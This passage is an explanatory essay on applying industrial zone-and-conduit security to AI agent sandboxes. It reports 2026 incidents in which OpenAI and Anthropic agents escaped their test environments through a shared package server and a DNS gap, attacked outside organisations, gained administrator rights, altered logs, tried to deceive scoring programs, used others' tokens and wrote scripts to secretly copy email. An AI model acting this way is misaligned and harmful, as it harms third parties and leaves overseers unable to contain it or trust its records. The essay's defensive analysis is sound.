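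RAND also concludes that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside" against a state attacker. It takes that more conventional approach for SL3, where it lists controls against 31 attack vectors that criminals and insiders could feasibly use. This division seems reasonable because a company can add controls to its existing systems gradually, while a special-purpose facility requires it to decide in advance what the model will be allowed to do.

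Inference made the conversion easier because a finished model is already stable. Training would be harder to convert, since researchers need to change the code and inspect the results. But even an inference facility differs from a factory because its product is data. A refinery ships its product by pipe or truck, so its owner can block every incoming command on the data link and still sell fuel. The inference facility's owner has to let data out for as long as the service runs.

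## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

An AI agent is a model that runs programs and uses other tools to complete a task. Developers train and test agents in *sandboxes*, environments meant to isolate the agents' programs from everything else. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their sandboxes and broke into other organizations' systems. Unlike the intruders at the Saudi and Polish plants, who worked their way in from outside, the agents started in the most restricted part of the network and looked for a way out.

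### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private collections of source code, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

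Each run had its own container with no direct internet connection. Agents often need to install software libraries, so OpenAI let the containers reach an internal package server that supplies them. Many workloads used the same credentials to access that server.

This server connected the agents to each other and, through previously unknown flaws, to the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, understands that the server's makers didn't design it to keep users apart. OpenAI's design was therefore partly at fault, because even a server without flaws would have let the agents communicate.

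Some OpenAI staff noticed the problem early. An agent posted the first message on 12 May, asking others for a missing file, and around 26 May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to the package server, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The agents' traffic crashed the server a week later, and responders then found that agents had gained administrator rights on it.

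OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early the next day. No further alert led to action until 19 July, 11 days later. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

The agents also took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. By 19 July they could read credentials for its security monitoring tool and had created connection points that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet. The intruders at the Polish wind farms had similar control over the firewalls there.

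OpenAI has since removed the package server from the research environment and is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations. High-risk agents must now run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network isolation. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into real systems belonging to three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The runs used an environment from Irregular, an outside testing company.

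Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the setup. The models didn't have to defeat any network control, so this was a configuration fault.

The earliest of the three incidents dates from April, and Anthropic identified them all on 24 July, the day after its review began. The two victims it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every internet path before the tests, or watching the logs in real time, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It stopped all its cyber tests on the first day of the review and is expanding its monitoring and vendor checks.

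The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from so few cases, but the results suggest that an owner shouldn't rely on the model's judgment to make up for a missing boundary.

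### The September training run

On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got past restrictions on internet access during training, this time on an ordinary search task. It had to use a stored copy of the web to identify the author of a blog post. When its searches failed, it sent questions to a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the service that translates computer names into network addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident.

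OpenAI's *safety case*, its argument that the training was safe enough, assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong. Monitoring raised an alert, but the expected automatic stop did not happen. Staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm the repair and test the system further. It also added blocking controls at two independent layers. Training had already penalized this behavior correctly, but the penalty alone evidently did not prevent it.

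### Threats from the workload itself

Industrial zoning assumes that threats come from outside or from people. A pump controller may have flaws, but it doesn't search for a route to the internet when it can't finish a task. An infected controller might, which is why NIST recommends strict rules for outbound traffic in plants. But a controller gets infected only after an earlier boundary has failed, while an agent can be a threat from the moment it starts. Guo and Tomlinson count agents as insiders for a similar reason.

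Agents that aren't learning to hack can also pose a danger. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but its sandbox blocked internet access. It tried to get around the restriction through the package server and failed.

Impossible tasks also played a large part in the July attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to copy, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so they could deceive it. In both accounts, the motive came from the task, and no outside attacker was involved.

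This complicates the risk assessment in part 3-2 of 62443, because the owner has to consider what a zone's contents could do to everyone outside it, as a chemical plant does when it plans for a toxic release. An owner might set a low security target for a sandbox full of fictional companies because it contains nothing worth stealing, but Anthropic now warns that capable agents are a substantial threat even where they have no access to sensitive information.

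The 62443 security levels also fit agents poorly, because every level above 1 is defined as protection against an attacker who means harm. The agents at OpenAI showed no evident malice toward Hugging Face, but METR found that they recognized the attack was outside their task, and they used previously unknown flaws. It would be safer to ignore motive and set the target level by the skill of the most capable model that will run in the sandbox. Since 62443 gives conduits their own levels, an owner can set a high target for the connections around a sandbox even if it contains nothing valuable.

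The number of agents matters as well. If each of *n* agents has an independent chance *p* of finding a gap, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. As an illustration, if each of 20,000 agents independently had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a gap in the test environment, the chance that at least one would find it is about 86%. A single human tester with the same odds would almost certainly miss it. An agent that found the gap could then tell the others through their messages.

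### Rules for outgoing connections

A sandbox needs rules for outgoing traffic that are at least as strict as those for incoming traffic. The NCSC advises that equipment inside an industrial plant should start every connection, which works when the owner trusts that equipment more than the network outside. For a sandbox with agents inside, this rule has to be reversed, so a trusted machine outside should start each connection and deliver what the agents need.

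A volume cap like the one in the SL5 draft standard would not help much, because an attack on another company can begin with a few short messages. The September agent sent only 18 more questions after confirming that its route worked. The owner has to restrict where data can go as well as how much can be sent.

Even a list of destinations is of little use if the agents are supposed to have open internet access. In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents such access without explicitly telling them how they could use it. According to OpenAI's account of outside cyber tests, GPT-5.6 Sol then took two unsanctioned actions, one of which was using another laboratory's publicly exposed access token. The limit that failed concerned what the agents were permitted to do, and a firewall can't enforce such a limit unless someone has specified it.

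A similar case became public in November. Researchers at Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and on 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organization. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents reached the real server again. This account comes from AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a secondhand report in Russian. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this.

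Office agents raise a different problem because they may need email, which part 3-3 of 62443 bars from industrial zones. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran the scripts, but if it had, the messages might have left through a permitted service.

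Stricter boundaries can also make agents more likely to probe them. OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings more often when they lacked the tools or internet access they expected. An owner who closes a connection should therefore check that the agents can still complete their tasks without it.

### Shared services as conduits

A service that several isolated workloads share is a conduit between them, even if its owner thinks of it only as a source of software. In the July incident, 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes would have had no intended way to reach each other without the package server. Because any two of them (719,400 possible pairs) could communicate through it, the sandboxes had become one zone for security purposes.

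A conduit table may not show this kind of connection because each row describes a single link. For example, one row might allow a sandbox to fetch software from a package server, and another might allow that server to fetch software from the internet. The sandbox might then be able to reach the internet through the package server, even though no row lists that connection.

To find these routes, the owner can draw every permitted connection as an arrow and follow the arrows from the sandbox. Any chain of arrows that ends outside is a possible exit and needs at least one control that would still work if the agents took over every machine before it. OpenAI's new rules reflect this idea by denying high-risk workloads "direct or transitive" internet access.

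The hypothetical site in the zone plan has a gap of its own. Its conduit table doesn't mention DNS, although thousands of servers would almost certainly need it. DNS is easy to forget because it runs in the background of nearly every network. If the site also trained agents, it would need a sandbox zone and entries for at least these services:

| Shared service | What the agents need from it | Suggested rule |
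|---|---|---|
| Package server | Approved software | Read-only copy; no outside connection |
| DNS | Addresses of a few internal machines | Answers from a fixed list only |
| Web cache | Stored pages | Staff add pages between runs; no live requests |
| Scoring program | A place to submit answers | Accepts one answer per run; agents can't read its files |
| Logging | Nothing | Agents can't read or change the records |

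Ordinary access permissions may not be enough to enforce such rules. METR notes that agents could leave messages on OpenAI's package server using only the permissions they needed to install software. A read-only copy of the server prevents this.

The logs need protection because agents may try to alter them. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, METR found that an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its graders and monitors. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless the monitors use a separate record. An owner can reduce the risk by recording traffic at the sandbox's boundary, on machines that the agents can't reach.

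A person or an automated system also has to act on the logs. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes of an alert. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds, much as a refinery's safety system shuts the process down without waiting for approval.

### How ordinary the failures were

A threat-hunting manager at the security vendor Forescout argues in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that security staff have dealt with overlooked connections for decades. On this view, the agents exposed the kind of mistake that an inventory of zones and conduits should catch. The published reports support this to different degrees.

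Anthropic's case best supports the use of zones and conduits. The company considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. Under IEC 62443, the link with Irregular's environment would have needed an entry listing the permitted traffic, and a simple test would have shown that the internet was reachable. The open connection is hard to explain any other way, though Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it makes its models look better.

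The September incident also looks fairly ordinary. A reviewer who traced every connection out of the training environment would have had good reason to ask whether the DNS server could reach the internet. But OpenAI had reviewed its research network after the July attack, and the gap remained two months later, so one careful review may not be enough.

The Hugging Face attack only partly supports the argument. Shared credentials, a server with connections on both sides and an alert that didn't stop the test are familiar failures. Engineers at the Saudi plant also missed a warning when they mistook the first sign of Triton for a mechanical fault. An inventory would have listed the package server, but many owners would still have trusted its software to block forbidden requests. The agents found several previously unknown flaws in that software within weeks, including a new one almost as soon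 as OpenAI had repaired the last.

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, meaning that the models' behavior was at fault as well as the network. According to the technical report, training sometimes rewarded agents for cheating or using forbidden tools, and such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. A zone plan can contain this behavior but can't correct it. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, the instructions and software it uses in its public products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than 100-fold, but the owner of a research cluster often has to work without those protections.

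Outsiders have checked only part of this evidence. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI tools that they call "often-unreliable". They studied the agents' behavior but did not examine OpenAI's repairs or its account of the earlier incidents. CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped validate the technical findings.

Reports on other incidents usually contain less detail. Manifold Security has collected 59 public reports of agents taking harmful actions that their operators didn't intend, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only about 14 of them (24%) fully disclosed the root cause, which is too few to show how often a conduit inventory would have revealed the problem.
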